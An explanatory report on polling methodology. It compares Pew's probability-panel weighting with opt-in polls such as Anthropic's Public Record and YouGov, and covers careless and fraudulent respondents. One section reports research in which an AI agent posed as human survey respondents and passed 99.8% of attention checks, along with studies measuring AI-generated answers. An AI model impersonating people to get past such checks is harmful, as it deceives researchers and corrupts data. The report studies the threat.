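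At a 3% response rate, nonresponse bias depends almost entirely on how much respondents' opinions differ from nonrespondents'. Weighting is meant to shrink that difference, and what remains seems to be small for many questions. In Pew's comparison, probability panels missed benchmarks by only 2.6 points on average, although they did much worse on voter turnout.

### Five steps from answers to an estimate

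Pew calculates the weights in this order:

1. Pew gives each panelist a base weight, which is one divided by that person's chance of recruitment. If Pew wrote to one home in 5,000 and two adults lived there, each had a chance of 1 in 10,000 and gets a base weight of 10,000. If Pew had sampled homes in that area at twice the rate, the base weight would be 5,000.
2. It calibrates the whole panel, adjusting the weights until the panel matches outside benchmarks. This step deals with people who ignored the recruitment letter or later left.
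3. It adjusts for selection into the particular wave. Every Asian panelist was certain to be in the Wave 187 sample. A panelist who had one chance in two has to count double, to represent similar members whom Pew left out.
4. It calibrates again, using only the people who responded, because the 13% who didn't respond to Wave 187 may differ from the rest.
5. It trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. In Wave 187 this means that the 51 or so people with the highest weights all get the weight at the 99th percentile, and a similar number at the bottom get the weight at the 1st.

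Trimming large weights makes an estimate more precise but adds a little bias. If the average weight is 1 and one respondent has a weight of 10, that person's answer affects the result as much as ten answers with average weight. Cutting the weight to 5 makes the estimate more stable but leaves people like that respondent slightly under-represented.

For Wave 195, Pew matched the panel to these benchmarks:

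| Variables | Benchmark source |
|---|---|
| Age; age by gender; education by gender and by age; race or ethnicity by education, gender and age; US or foreign birth among Hispanic and Asian adults; years lived in the US; region by metropolitan status | 2024 American Community Survey, from the Census Bureau |
| Volunteering | 2023 Current Population Survey supplement on volunteering and civic life |
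| Frequency of internet use; religious affiliation; party by race or ethnicity and by age | Pew's 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey |
| Turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election | Official results for vote choice; University of Florida estimates for turnout; 2023 American Community Survey for the number of eligible voters |

The variables in the first row are ordinary demographics. Pew adds the others because people who take surveys also differ from the rest of the public in ways that age, race and education don't capture.

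Volunteering is one example. Pew Research Center's *How we measured Americans’ engagement in public life* reports that people who are active in public life are more likely to take surveys. It also found that the least engaged Americans tend to trust news organisations less than others. If their distrust extends to technology companies, a sample with too many volunteers would make the public look more trusting than it is.

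Internet use matters because nearly all panelists answer online, and people who are constantly online are probably more familiar with AI products. The list has no measure of AI use itself. The evidence on religion comes from AmeriSpeak, a similar panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) reports that people who joined only after extra persuasion were more likely to attend church than those who joined at the first attempt, so a panel that relied on willing recruits would tend to be too secular.

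Pew weights on political variables to correct errors like those of 2016, 2020 and 2024, when many polls, including some of Pew's, underestimated support for Donald Trump. Pew has weighted the panel on party since 2014, but party alone doesn't account for people who vote for another party's candidate. Its 2025 surveys still tended to have slightly too many Kamala Harris voters, so in June 2025 it added 2024 vote choice to the weighting. Soon after an election, Pew asks most panelists how they voted, and it checks official records to see whether they did. Weighting on turnout also corrects for the excess of voters found in earlier panels.

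The adjustment for past vote usually has little effect. It moved 182 of 184 estimates by one point or less in Pew's surveys of April and June 2025. Even a substantial political imbalance would hardly change the share of people who lack confidence in AI companies. In Wave 187, that share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. If the sample contained 5 points too many Democrats and 5 too few Republicans, the national figure would be 0.6 points too high (0.05 × 12).

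The benchmarks also contain errors. The Census Bureau doesn't ask people for their religion or party, so Pew estimates these with its reference survey, which it sends to a new sample of addresses every year. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that 2,694 of that year's 5,511 respondents answered on paper, so the survey reaches many people who might never join a mostly online panel. But its margin of error is 1.8 points for all adults and 4.7 points for Hispanic adults, according to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026). Pew uses the survey to set party targets within racial and ethnic groups, and a margin of error calculated from the panel's weights doesn't include the error in those targets.

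### Raking by hand

Matching a sample to one benchmark takes a single multiplication per group, but several benchmarks are harder to match because each correction disturbs the others. The usual solution is raking, which Pew reports using for its 2025 address survey. Raking corrects one variable at a time and repeats the process until all of them fit.

Suppose 100 people say whether they trust AI companies. Sixty of them are graduates, compared with 40% of the population, and 40 are under 50, compared with half of the population. The table gives each group's total weight after every weighting step.

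| Group | Share who trust | Respondents | Pass 1, education | Pass 1, age | Pass 2, education | Pass 2, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 50 | 40% | 30 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| Graduates 50 and over | 50% | 30 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Non-graduates under 50 | 20% | 10 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Non-graduates 50 and over | 30% | 30 | 45.0 | 34.6 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
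| Estimated trust | | 38.0% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 33.1% |

The first pass starts with education. Graduates have a total weight of 60 and should have 40, so the pollster multiplies each graduate's weight by 40/60 and each non-graduate's by 60/40. Education is now right, but people under 50 have a total of 35 and should have 50. The pollster multiplies their weights by 50/35 and those of older people by 50/65, which corrects age but raises the graduates' total from 40 to 44.

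The second pass repeats both corrections with smaller multipliers. Afterwards the age groups are exactly right and graduates total 40.3, which is close enough for this example. Software would continue until the remaining gap was negligible. Trust falls from 38% to 33% because the sample had too many graduates and older people, and both groups are more trusting in this example.

Raking makes the weighted sample match the population on each variable, but not necessarily on combinations of variables. Young graduates end up at 27% of the weighted sample, but their true share could be 20% with the same overall shares for age and education. That error would not change the trust estimate here, because younger people are 10 points less trusting than older people in both education groups. If 60% of young graduates trusted AI companies instead of 40%, the raked estimate would be 38.4% and the true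 figure 37%. Pew reduces this problem by raking on combinations such as education by age.

### What weighting costs in precision

At the end of the example, each young non-graduate has a weight of 2.34 and each older graduate a weight of 0.46. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. The design effect measures the loss. It is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Pew approximates it as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. SSRS (2026) uses a formula that gives the same result:

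$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2} = 1 + \left(\frac{\text{SD}(w)}{\text{mean}(w)}\right)^2$$

In the raking example, the design effect is 1.29, so the 100 respondents have an effective sample size of 100 / 1.29, or about 78. The weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 78 people, but weighting brings its mix of ages and education levels much closer to the population's.

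Readers can usually recover the design effect of a published poll without seeing the weights. A simple random sample of 5,119 people would have a margin of error of 1.37 points, and Pew reports 1.6 for Wave 187. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so

$$\text{deff} = \left(\frac{1.6}{1.37}\right)^2 \approx 1.36$$

This is approximate because Pew rounds the margin to one decimal place. The unrounded margin could be from 1.55 to 1.65 percentage points, so the design effect is between 1.28 and 1.45 and the effective sample size is between about 3,500 and 4,000.

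The calculation also allows comparisons with other surveys. For Wave 194, Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports 9,750 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ipsos KnowledgePanel and 5K Omnibus Methodology* covers an October 2025 survey of 5,357 members of KnowledgePanel, which the research company Ipsos runs. The last two design effects in the table are published figures, and the others are calculated from the rounded margins of error.

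| Survey | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Published margin | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, Wave 187 | 5,119 | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.36 | 3,750 |
| Pew, Wave 195 | 3,488 | 1.66 | 1.8 | 1.18 | 2,960 |
| Pew, Wave 194 | 9,750 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.99 | 4,900 |
| Pew, 2025 address survey | 5,393 | 1.33 | 1.9 | 2.03 | 2,660 |
| KnowledgePanel, October 2025 | 5,357 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 5,010 |
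| SSRS Opinion Panel, July 2026 | 1,031 | 3.05 | 3.4 | 1.23 | 840 |

Wave 194 had almost twice as many respondents as Wave 187, but its effective sample size was only about 30% larger. This is probably because Pew invited 11,184 people to Wave 194, which must have been nearly the whole panel. When Pew needs only half the panel, it can choose a group that already resembles the population and needs less weighting.

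KnowledgePanel's design effect is very low for a similar reason. Ipsos first weights its whole panel to match the population and then gives members with high weights a better chance of selection, so the people it selects can all start with a weight of about 1. A low design effect doesn't prove that a survey is accurate, because giving every respondent the same weight would produce a design effect of exactly 1 without correcting any of the sample's bias.

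### How other probability panels differ

AmeriSpeak makes the greatest effort to recruit reluctant people. NORC first contacts households by post and telephone, which recruits about 6% of them. It then picks roughly one in five of the households that didn't respond, offers them more money and, in most years, sends interviewers to their homes. About 28% of these households join. Those that join make up a third of AmeriSpeak's active households, and their base weights are about five times as large as those of other households because each also represents households that NORC didn't pursue.

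NORC reports cumulative response rates of 12% to 18% for typical AmeriSpeak surveys, compared with Pew's 3%. Much of the gap comes from how the two organizations calculate the rate. Since 2025 NORC has followed the industry standard, which does not account for people who joined the panel and later left, although NORC argues that the standard should change. Calculated the same way, Pew's rate for Wave 195 would rise to 7.6% (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.86). NORC also counts a household as recruited if any adult in it joins, whereas Pew has to recruit one particular person.

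KnowledgePanel recruits whole households by post and gives tablets and data plans to those without internet access. It had about 61,000 active members in 2025, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026). An average of 3% of members left each month, compared with 5.7% of those aged 18 to 29. At that rate, about half of the young members would leave within a year. Young adults are among the people who trust AI companies least, so their departure could bias estimates of trust if those who stay hold different views.

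Ipsos raked the October 2025 survey on demographic variables and Hispanic respondents' main language, but not on party, religion or past vote. Party can be used in weighting at an earlier stage, since Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* lists it among the variables typically used to weight the whole panel before a sample is drawn.

The SSRS Opinion Panel most resembles Pew's, which SSRS also operates. SSRS recruits for its own panel mainly by post but adds people through random calls to prepaid mobile phones. It weights on party, religion, internet use and civic engagement, and trims the weights at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which is heavier trimming than Pew's. For its July 2026 survey, it invited 1,926 panelists and received 1,031 responses within five days. It reports a cumulative response rate of 2.0%, which does not account for people who had left the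 panel.

Gallup recruits its panel of about 100,000 people through random telephone numbers and addresses. It can reach offline members by post or phone. In 2022 about 10% of the people it approached joined, and about 40% of members responded to a typical week-long survey. Gallup's standard weights adjust for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, and it makes other adjustments when a study needs them.

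Gallup's 27% figure for trust in businesses to use AI responsibly probably comes from this panel. If Republicans, the most trusting group, were less willing to respond and Gallup used only its standard weights, the 27% would be slightly too low.

### People who never respond

All of these panels assume that weighting leaves no hidden selection between people who respond and people who never do. If *x* stands for a person's age, education, party and other weighting variables, the assumption is

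$$P(\text{trust} \mid x, \text{responds}) = P(\text{trust} \mid x, \text{does not respond})$$

Pollsters can partly test this by trying harder to reach people and then checking whether the late joiners differ from the early ones. In a 2024 experiment, SSRS sent every household three mailings, and a random group also got two more mailings, a paper questionnaire and attempts to reach them by phone. The extra effort roughly doubled the share who joined. After SSRS weighted both groups to the same demographics, most of their attitudes and behaviours were similar, but a smaller share of the group that got the extra effort said they had voted in the last presidential election.

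NORC found more differences. The people it recruited through follow-up tend to be more conservative than its other panelists, less interested in current events and less knowledgeable about science. However, Ipsos describes a study, published in 2007, in which researchers telephoned more than 600 people who had refused to join KnowledgePanel. Their answers about risk factors for alcohol dependence did not differ significantly from those of panel members.

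The assumption therefore seems to work better for some subjects than for others, and it may work less well for trust in AI companies. People who take little interest in news or science probably have weaker opinions about the industry. If so, Pew's survey would understate the share of adults who are unsure and overstate the shares who have or lack confidence. In Wave 187, 7% were unsure or didn't answer. If 20% of all adults were unsure and the rest split in the same way as the respondents who gave an opinion, 51% would lack confidence instead of 59%.

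These studies can't settle the question, because everyone in them eventually answered some survey questions. People who ignore five mailings and a phone call may be even more unusual. But NORC could learn a good deal at little cost, since it knows which AmeriSpeak members joined only after follow-up. It could ask all its members about trust in AI companies, weight the early and late joiners to the same benchmarks, and compare their answers. A large gap would be a strong warning that the people no panel reaches may also have different views.

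## How accurate opt-in polls are

Pew Research Center chooses whom it tries to recruit, though only a small share respond, while members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up. Pollsters who use an opt-in panel have to assume that people who sign up to take surveys for rewards hold the same opinions as people of the same age, education and so on who never would. Researchers have tested this assumption by running opt-in and probability surveys side by side. The results matter for Anthropic's Public Record, which found that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, because all its respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel.

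### Anthropic's Public Record

Anthropic designed the survey as 52 separate samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. YouGov collected the answers between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic published the first results in June 2026. Within each state, YouGov set targets, called quotas, for the number of participants by age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Quotas can give a sample the right number of young women, for example, but they have no effect on which young women sign up. YouGov also couldn't always find enough people. In Alaska, it got 232 of the roughly 1,000 it was aiming for.

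Several other institutions scored only slightly higher than AI companies. State and local government got 19%, and the federal government and international bodies got 20% each. Independent experts got 43%.

As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in these results. Self-interest doesn't readily explain the 15%, which is unflattering to the whole industry, but other findings are more convenient. In the same announcement, Anthropic promoted its proposal for mandatory independent safety testing of frontier models, which fits well with high trust in independent experts and with the 71% who want the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered any answers, but a sponsor also decides which institutions to list and how to group the answers. For example, Anthropic counted people as worried about a harm if they picked any of the top four steps on a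 five-step scale. With a stricter definition, the share worried about job losses would be lower than 64%.

Anthropic weighted the answers only by state and the four traits it used for the quotas. Pew also weights by party, past vote, religion, internet use and volunteering. Of these, leaving out internet use is the most likely to affect the estimate of trust in AI companies. People who take online surveys for rewards probably spend more time online than average, and the heaviest AI users in Anthropic's survey were more trusting than other respondents, so the 15% may be slightly too high. Leaving out party probably matters less, since even a substantial political imbalance would hardly have changed Pew's figure.

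### A margin of error without random selection

Anthropic reports a national margin of sampling error of 0.6 points. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of 0.43, so the implied design effect is

$$\text{deff} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.43}\right)^2 \approx 1.95$$

and the effective sample size is about 26,700. Because Anthropic rounds the margin to one decimal place, the effective size could be anywhere from about 23,000 to 32,000. Most of the loss probably comes from the very unequal weights that the state samples require. Even so, the effective sample is about seven times as large as that of Pew's Wave 187.

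Neither the margin of error nor the effective sample size accounts for bias. In a sample this large, even a tiny correlation between taking part and trusting AI companies can cause much more error than chance does. Statisticians call this the data defect correlation.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for survey researchers in the United States, restricts the use of margins of error for opt-in polls. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), a pollster with a non-probability sample may publish a measure of precision only if the report defines it and describes in detail the statistical model behind it, how the pollster checked the model's assumptions, and how the pollster calculated the measure. Otherwise, the report must state that the sample is non-probability, explain how this may affect conclusions about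 the population, and give no measure of precision. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, including non-members.

Anthropic's methodology appendix doesn't meet this standard because it gives the margin without describing a model or any check on its assumptions. The announcement calls the survey "nationally representative" and says the respondents came from YouGov's online panel, but it doesn't say that this is a non-probability sample, which the code also requires.

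Just Capital, an American non-profit that surveys the public about how companies should behave, polled 1,000 adults about AI in August 2026. It found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development and that 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* takes the more cautious approach of giving no margin of error, on the grounds that nobody can calculate one for a non-probability sample. Readers might mistakenly conclude that Anthropic's survey is more rigorous because it reports a margin.

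AAPOR's rule still allows pollsters to calculate a measure of precision for opt-in polls, and its guidance (2016) lists four common approaches. One is resampling, in which the analyst repeatedly draws random sets of respondents from the sample and measures how much the estimate varies between them. This shows how stable the result is among the kind of people who joined the panel, but it can't detect a bias that all the sets share. Another approach uses credible intervals, which depend on a statistical model rather than on random selection. AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) warned readers not to confuse these with the margin of sampling error.

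In its methodology statement, CHIP50, a survey project covering all 50 states, calls significance tests and confidence intervals for non-probability samples "technically inappropriate" but says it follows common practice by using them. Langer, a pollster who is sharply critical of opt-in samples, quotes the statement in the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research* (2026).

### Pew's test against known facts

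The best way to measure the typical error in opt-in polls is to ask questions with known answers. In June and July 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six samples of about 5,000 each. Three came from probability panels, including Pew's own. The other three were opt-in samples, one from a marketplace that combines many panels, one from a single panel, and one from both kinds of source. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and education, as Anthropic's did.

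Pew then compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and official records, on subjects such as work, health, family and voting. For each benchmark, it calculated the average gap between the survey and the official figure across all the answer choices. For example, if a survey found that 15% of people smoked daily and the official figure was 9%, the gap for that answer would be 6 points. The average gap across all 28 benchmarks was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

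All three probability panels had smaller errors (2.3, 2.5 and 3.0 points) than any of the three opt-in samples (5.0, 6.1 and 6.4 points). The probability panel with the lowest cumulative response rate, 1.4%, had the smallest error, though three panels are too few to establish a pattern.

Pew weighted all six samples the same way, using party, religion, internet use, volunteering and voter registration as well as demographics. The opt-in samples still missed by 5.8 points, even though Pew used many more weighting variables than Anthropic. Adding those variables to the Public Record would be sensible, but Pew's results give little reason to expect this to make the survey as accurate as a probability panel.

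Opt-in samples did especially badly on government benefits and employment. The table shows some of the largest errors.

| Benchmark | Average error of the opt-in samples (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Received food stamps in the past year | 16 too high |
| Received Social Security in the past year | 15 too high |
| Received unemployment compensation in the past year | 10 too high |
| Worked for pay in the past week | 12 too low |
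| Has never tried vaping | 12 too low |
| Has a food allergy | 6 too high, against a true figure of 9% |

They also did much worse among some groups than others. Pew Research Center could check 25 of the benchmarks within groups, and found these average errors:

| Group | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black adults | 3.8 | 7.2 |
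| High school education or less | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Among people aged 65 and over, the opt-in samples were off by only 2.6 points, which made them nearly as accurate as the probability panels. This difference in accuracy by age is a problem for research on trust in AI developers, because young adults are among the least trusting groups in probability polls. A large gap between generations in an opt-in poll might reflect a difference in data quality.

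The opt-in samples were more accurate than the probability panels on turnout in the 2020 presidential election, however. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure and the third was 3 points too high, while all three probability panels overstated it by 8 or 9 points. The panels had too many civically active people, and weighting on volunteering and voter registration had not fully corrected for this. Pew now weights on turnout itself.

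Pew isn't a neutral judge in this test, since it owns one of the panels, chose the benchmarks, and used a weighting method it had developed for its own surveys. It acknowledges that different weights or benchmarks might have changed the samples' relative accuracy. But a few choices about method are unlikely to explain a gap this large, with no overlap between the two groups. Pew also kept the suppliers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether YouGov was among them.

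It's less clear how well the result applies to trust. Nearly all the benchmarks are facts about people's lives, because there are no official records of what people think. The benchmark closest to an opinion is how people voted in 2020, and both kinds of sample were consistently accurate on it. The 5.8 points are therefore a reasonable indication of how much error can remain after weighting, but not an estimate of the error in Anthropic's 15%.

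Pollsters could still report such errors more openly. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that they publish a total margin of error, which combines sampling error with every other kind. Their measure is the square root of the largest plausible average squared error. If the bias is no larger than *B*, this is

$$\text{total margin} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + B^2}$$

where SE is the standard error, or the margin of sampling error divided by 1.96. Suppose that *B* is the average error of each kind of sample in Pew's test. For Anthropic's survey, SE is 0.3 points and *B* is 5.8, so the total is 5.8. For Pew's Wave 187, SE is 0.8 and *B* is 2.6, so the total is 2.7. Anthropic's advantage in sample size makes no visible difference. These totals are only illustrations, since the bias on a particular question could be larger or smaller than average, but they give a better sense of the two surveys' relative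 accuracy than 0.6 against 1.6.

### Later comparisons

Studies since Pew's mostly agree that opt-in samples are less accurate. *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (Rohr, Silber and Felderer, 2025) tested a common defence of opt-in surveys, that they may get percentages wrong but still correctly describe how variables relate. It found opt-in surveys clearly less accurate than probability surveys on single percentages. The differences were smaller for relationships between two or more variables, but depended heavily on the variables chosen. Weighting helped only somewhat.

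Rohr and colleagues also found that even three opt-in surveys from the same online panel differed noticeably in accuracy. One accurate survey is therefore weak evidence that the supplier's next one will be accurate. This matters for the Public Record, which Anthropic plans to repeat.

The most accurate type of sample can depend on the question. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024) uses the 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey, an American study that combined probability and opt-in respondents. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from it, varying the mix of probability and opt-in respondents, and compared the results with benchmarks. They found that an all-probability sample was the most accurate overall for measuring internet access at home, but tests on a question about childbirths pointed to a different conclusion. The researchers argue for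 repeating such tests regularly because the best method for a question may change over time.

The comparison closest to the subject of AI comes from GESIS, a German social science institute. In 2023 it recruited 1,768 people for a panel through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 800 from ALLBUS, a long-running survey that uses random sampling. It then asked both groups about AI. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) measures the difference between them with the average absolute relative bias:

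$$\text{AARB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|p_k^{\text{ads}} - p_k^{\text{random}}|}{p_k^{\text{random}}}$$

Here *K* is the number of answers and each *p* is the share of a group giving answer *k*. The result was 37% for a question about using ChatGPT and 15% for four statements about AI. People who had responded to an advertisement were twice as likely to use ChatGPT regularly.

These are relative differences, which can make small gaps look large. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other use ChatGPT regularly, the relative difference is 100% but the gap is 5 percentage points. If half of the random sample agreed with a statement about AI, a 15% relative difference would be 7.5 points. Chance would usually account for less than 2 of those points in samples of this size. The ALLBUS group isn't a perfect benchmark, since its members also had to agree to join the panel.

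Recruiting through social media thus seems to distort estimates of AI use more than estimates of attitudes to AI. This is mildly encouraging for opt-in polls on trust in AI companies, since trust is an attitude. Claims about how trust differs between users and non-users are more doubtful, because they depend on measuring both use and trust correctly.

Companies that sell samples also publish comparisons. EMI, an American supplier, reported in March 2026 that the share of people who had used ChatGPT in the past month ranged from 26% to 55% depending on the panel. But EMI's business is combining panels, and its *The Generative AI Popularity Content* (2026) uses the result to argue for combining them carefully. Without details of how the panels' members differ or how EMI weighted them, the figures are mainly a reason for independent researchers to investigate.

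### How careless answers inflate rare opinions

Much of the error in Pew's opt-in samples seems to come from false answers rather than from a shortage of certain kinds of people. Pew uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who want the reward for finishing a survey and make little or no effort to answer truthfully. Many of them say "yes" to almost everything, perhaps because they expect a "no" to end the survey early. For example, they might fear that a survey of people who vape will turn them away if they say they have never vaped.

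These people distort percentages in the same way as those who agree with any statement, and the distortion is greatest for rare opinions. If 8% of respondents are careless, an opinion that 60% of everyone else holds appears to have 63% support (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.60). An opinion that 2% of everyone else holds appears to have nearly 10% support, and about four in five of the people who express it are careless respondents. In Pew's February survey, 2% of adults had "a great deal" of confidence in AI companies. If a careless group of this size always chose the most positive answer, that figure would be about five times as high.

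The 8% is realistic for some samples. Pew Research Center found that on average 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. The figure was 15% among those who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 1% or 2% for each group in the probability panels. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, but official data show that 0.1% of adults had received that many.

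Quality checks caught few of these people. The company that ran the opt-in surveys removed 69 to 104 people (around 2%) from each sample of about 5,000 for answering too fast, choosing the same option repeatedly or taking the survey more than once. Langer says that a sales representative for one panel put the typical share of respondents removed at 3%, but that Langer's own firm usually removes 15% or more.

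Weighting can't remove careless answers either, and may give them more influence. Pew thinks it likely that people who lie about vaping also lie about their age and ethnicity. If a pollster has too few young Hispanic respondents and weights up those it has, it may be weighting up people who are neither young nor Hispanic. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), prompted by Pew's study, notes that more sophisticated techniques for making opt-in samples more representative also assume that the answers are accurate. Even when answers are honest, such weights depend on strong assumptions because they rest on an estimate of each person's unknown chance of taking part, warns OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department.

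False answers have produced several well-known errors. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* mentions an earlier Pew study in which 12% of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew also asked its own panel the question behind a widely reported opt-in finding about Holocaust denial among young Americans, and did not reproduce the result.

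One such error involved YouGov, the company that supplied Anthropic's sample. A survey YouGov ran in 2024 for the Bible Society, a British charity, found that 12% of adults went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The rise was steepest among young adults. But in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random sampling, the share of adults who were Christians and went to church monthly fell from 12% to 9% over the same period.

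YouGov later reanalysed its data and concluded that fraudulent respondents had changed the key result by a few points. It blamed its failure to apply anti-fraud measures properly. The Bible Society withdrew the study in March 2026. YouGov has since strengthened its checks and says that fewer than 1% of its UK panellists now fail them. This figure is self-reported and covers a different country from Anthropic's survey.

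YouGov's account of what went wrong also suggests that the Public Record may be weakest in the smallest states. Fraudulent accounts are more common in hard-to-reach groups, because genuine respondents are scarce and fraudsters expect more surveys and rewards for claiming to belong to these groups. Requiring 1,000 people from almost every state creates the same scarcity in the smallest states. The national figure depends little on those states, so any resulting error would mostly affect comparisons between them.

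### False links between answers

Careless respondents can also create a relationship where none exists. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey about AI and 80 of them say "yes" to everything. Of the 920 who answer honestly, 184 use AI every day, and half of both users and non-users trust AI companies. In the results, 264 people will appear to be daily users, of whom 172 (92 honest and 80 careless) say they trust AI companies. Trust therefore appears to be 65% among daily users and 50% among everyone else.

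In Just Capital's survey, daily AI users were more likely than the public to agree with points both for and against slowing AI development. More of them supported a slowdown (78% against 72%) and said it would increase their trust (72% against 55%), but more also said that a pause would cause major problems, such as more competition from Chinese models (46% against 33%). Daily users may really hold all these views, since people who know more about AI could see both more risks in it and more problems with a pause. But a group containing many careless respondents would also agree more with everything, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

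The same question arises over Anthropic's heaviest users, who made up about 6% of the sample after weighting and were more trusting of every institution listed. They were less worried than others about every harm, which seems to be evidence against a habit of saying "yes". But respondents first flagged the harms that concerned them and then rated how worried they were, so a person in a hurry might have learned to flag nothing. Anthropic could settle this by checking how many of its 2,717 heavy users gave impossible or contradictory answers elsewhere.

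### Answers from AI systems

Pollsters can no longer be almost certain that a survey response that is coherent throughout came from a person, as Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in PNAS. Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots.

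Westwood's experiment showed that AI systems can take surveys undetected, but could not show how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has confused three things: people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer, AI agents that complete a survey from a link they are given, and agents that hold their own accounts on a survey panel undetected for months. They say Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. On a well-run panel, an agent would also need a believable history and would have to avoid checks that compare behaviour across accounts and surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot test the result.

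PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise the company. That gives them a reason to play down the problem, but their distinction is sound, since an attention check is only one of the obstacles a fraudulent account has to get past.

Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how common AI-generated answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that an AI had probably written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

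Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool. Two authors work for the company and a third once advised it. In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people, but the AI surveys came from only five systems, one of them made by Prolific. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The study also used participants with good records on their platforms, so the 1% figure may not apply to surveys that accept anyone.

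*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. Of 211 people who took a survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of a set of AI-detection tests. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents did. Verasight, whose June poll asked whether AI companies do more good or more harm, had a failure rate of 8.6%, but with only 105 respondents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

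People at home may fail a test because they paste in text or look things up, which they couldn't easily do in front of a researcher, so a failure doesn't prove that an AI gave the answers. This behavior and Gordon's use of participants with good records may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Both studies found that most platforms did far better than the worst one, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI has ruined online polling.

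Even a few percent of false answers could matter in surveys about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. False answers in an AI poll may therefore make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. If 6% of the answers in Verasight's June poll were false, the share of genuine respondents who thought AI companies do more harm could be between 33% and 39%, compared with the published 37%.

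Traditional fraud may still be the larger problem. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that respondents who looked like bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the survey payments. Langer describes a case in which US prosecutors charged eight people over $10 million of fabricated survey data. The accused included senior staff at the survey company, so checks on individual respondents would not have helped.

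### Why fraudsters prefer opt-in panels

Members of probability panels could also use AI to answer questions, but Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of survey methods at Pew, told Gramlich that they have little reason to. Someone who created five fake accounts on opt-in panels and had each complete 200 surveys a day, at a dollar per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month.

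The $30,000 is a hypothetical maximum that assumes the panels offer enough surveys and never notice anything odd. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an agent from a designer who knew their tests in advance. The agent escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid only $1. That cost may fall quickly. Kennedy's argument is still a persuasive explanation of why fraud concentrates on opt-in panels, and it fits Pew's finding that careless "yes" answers were several times as common there, but it isn't a measure of how much fraud a particular poll contains.

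### What opt-in polls can measure

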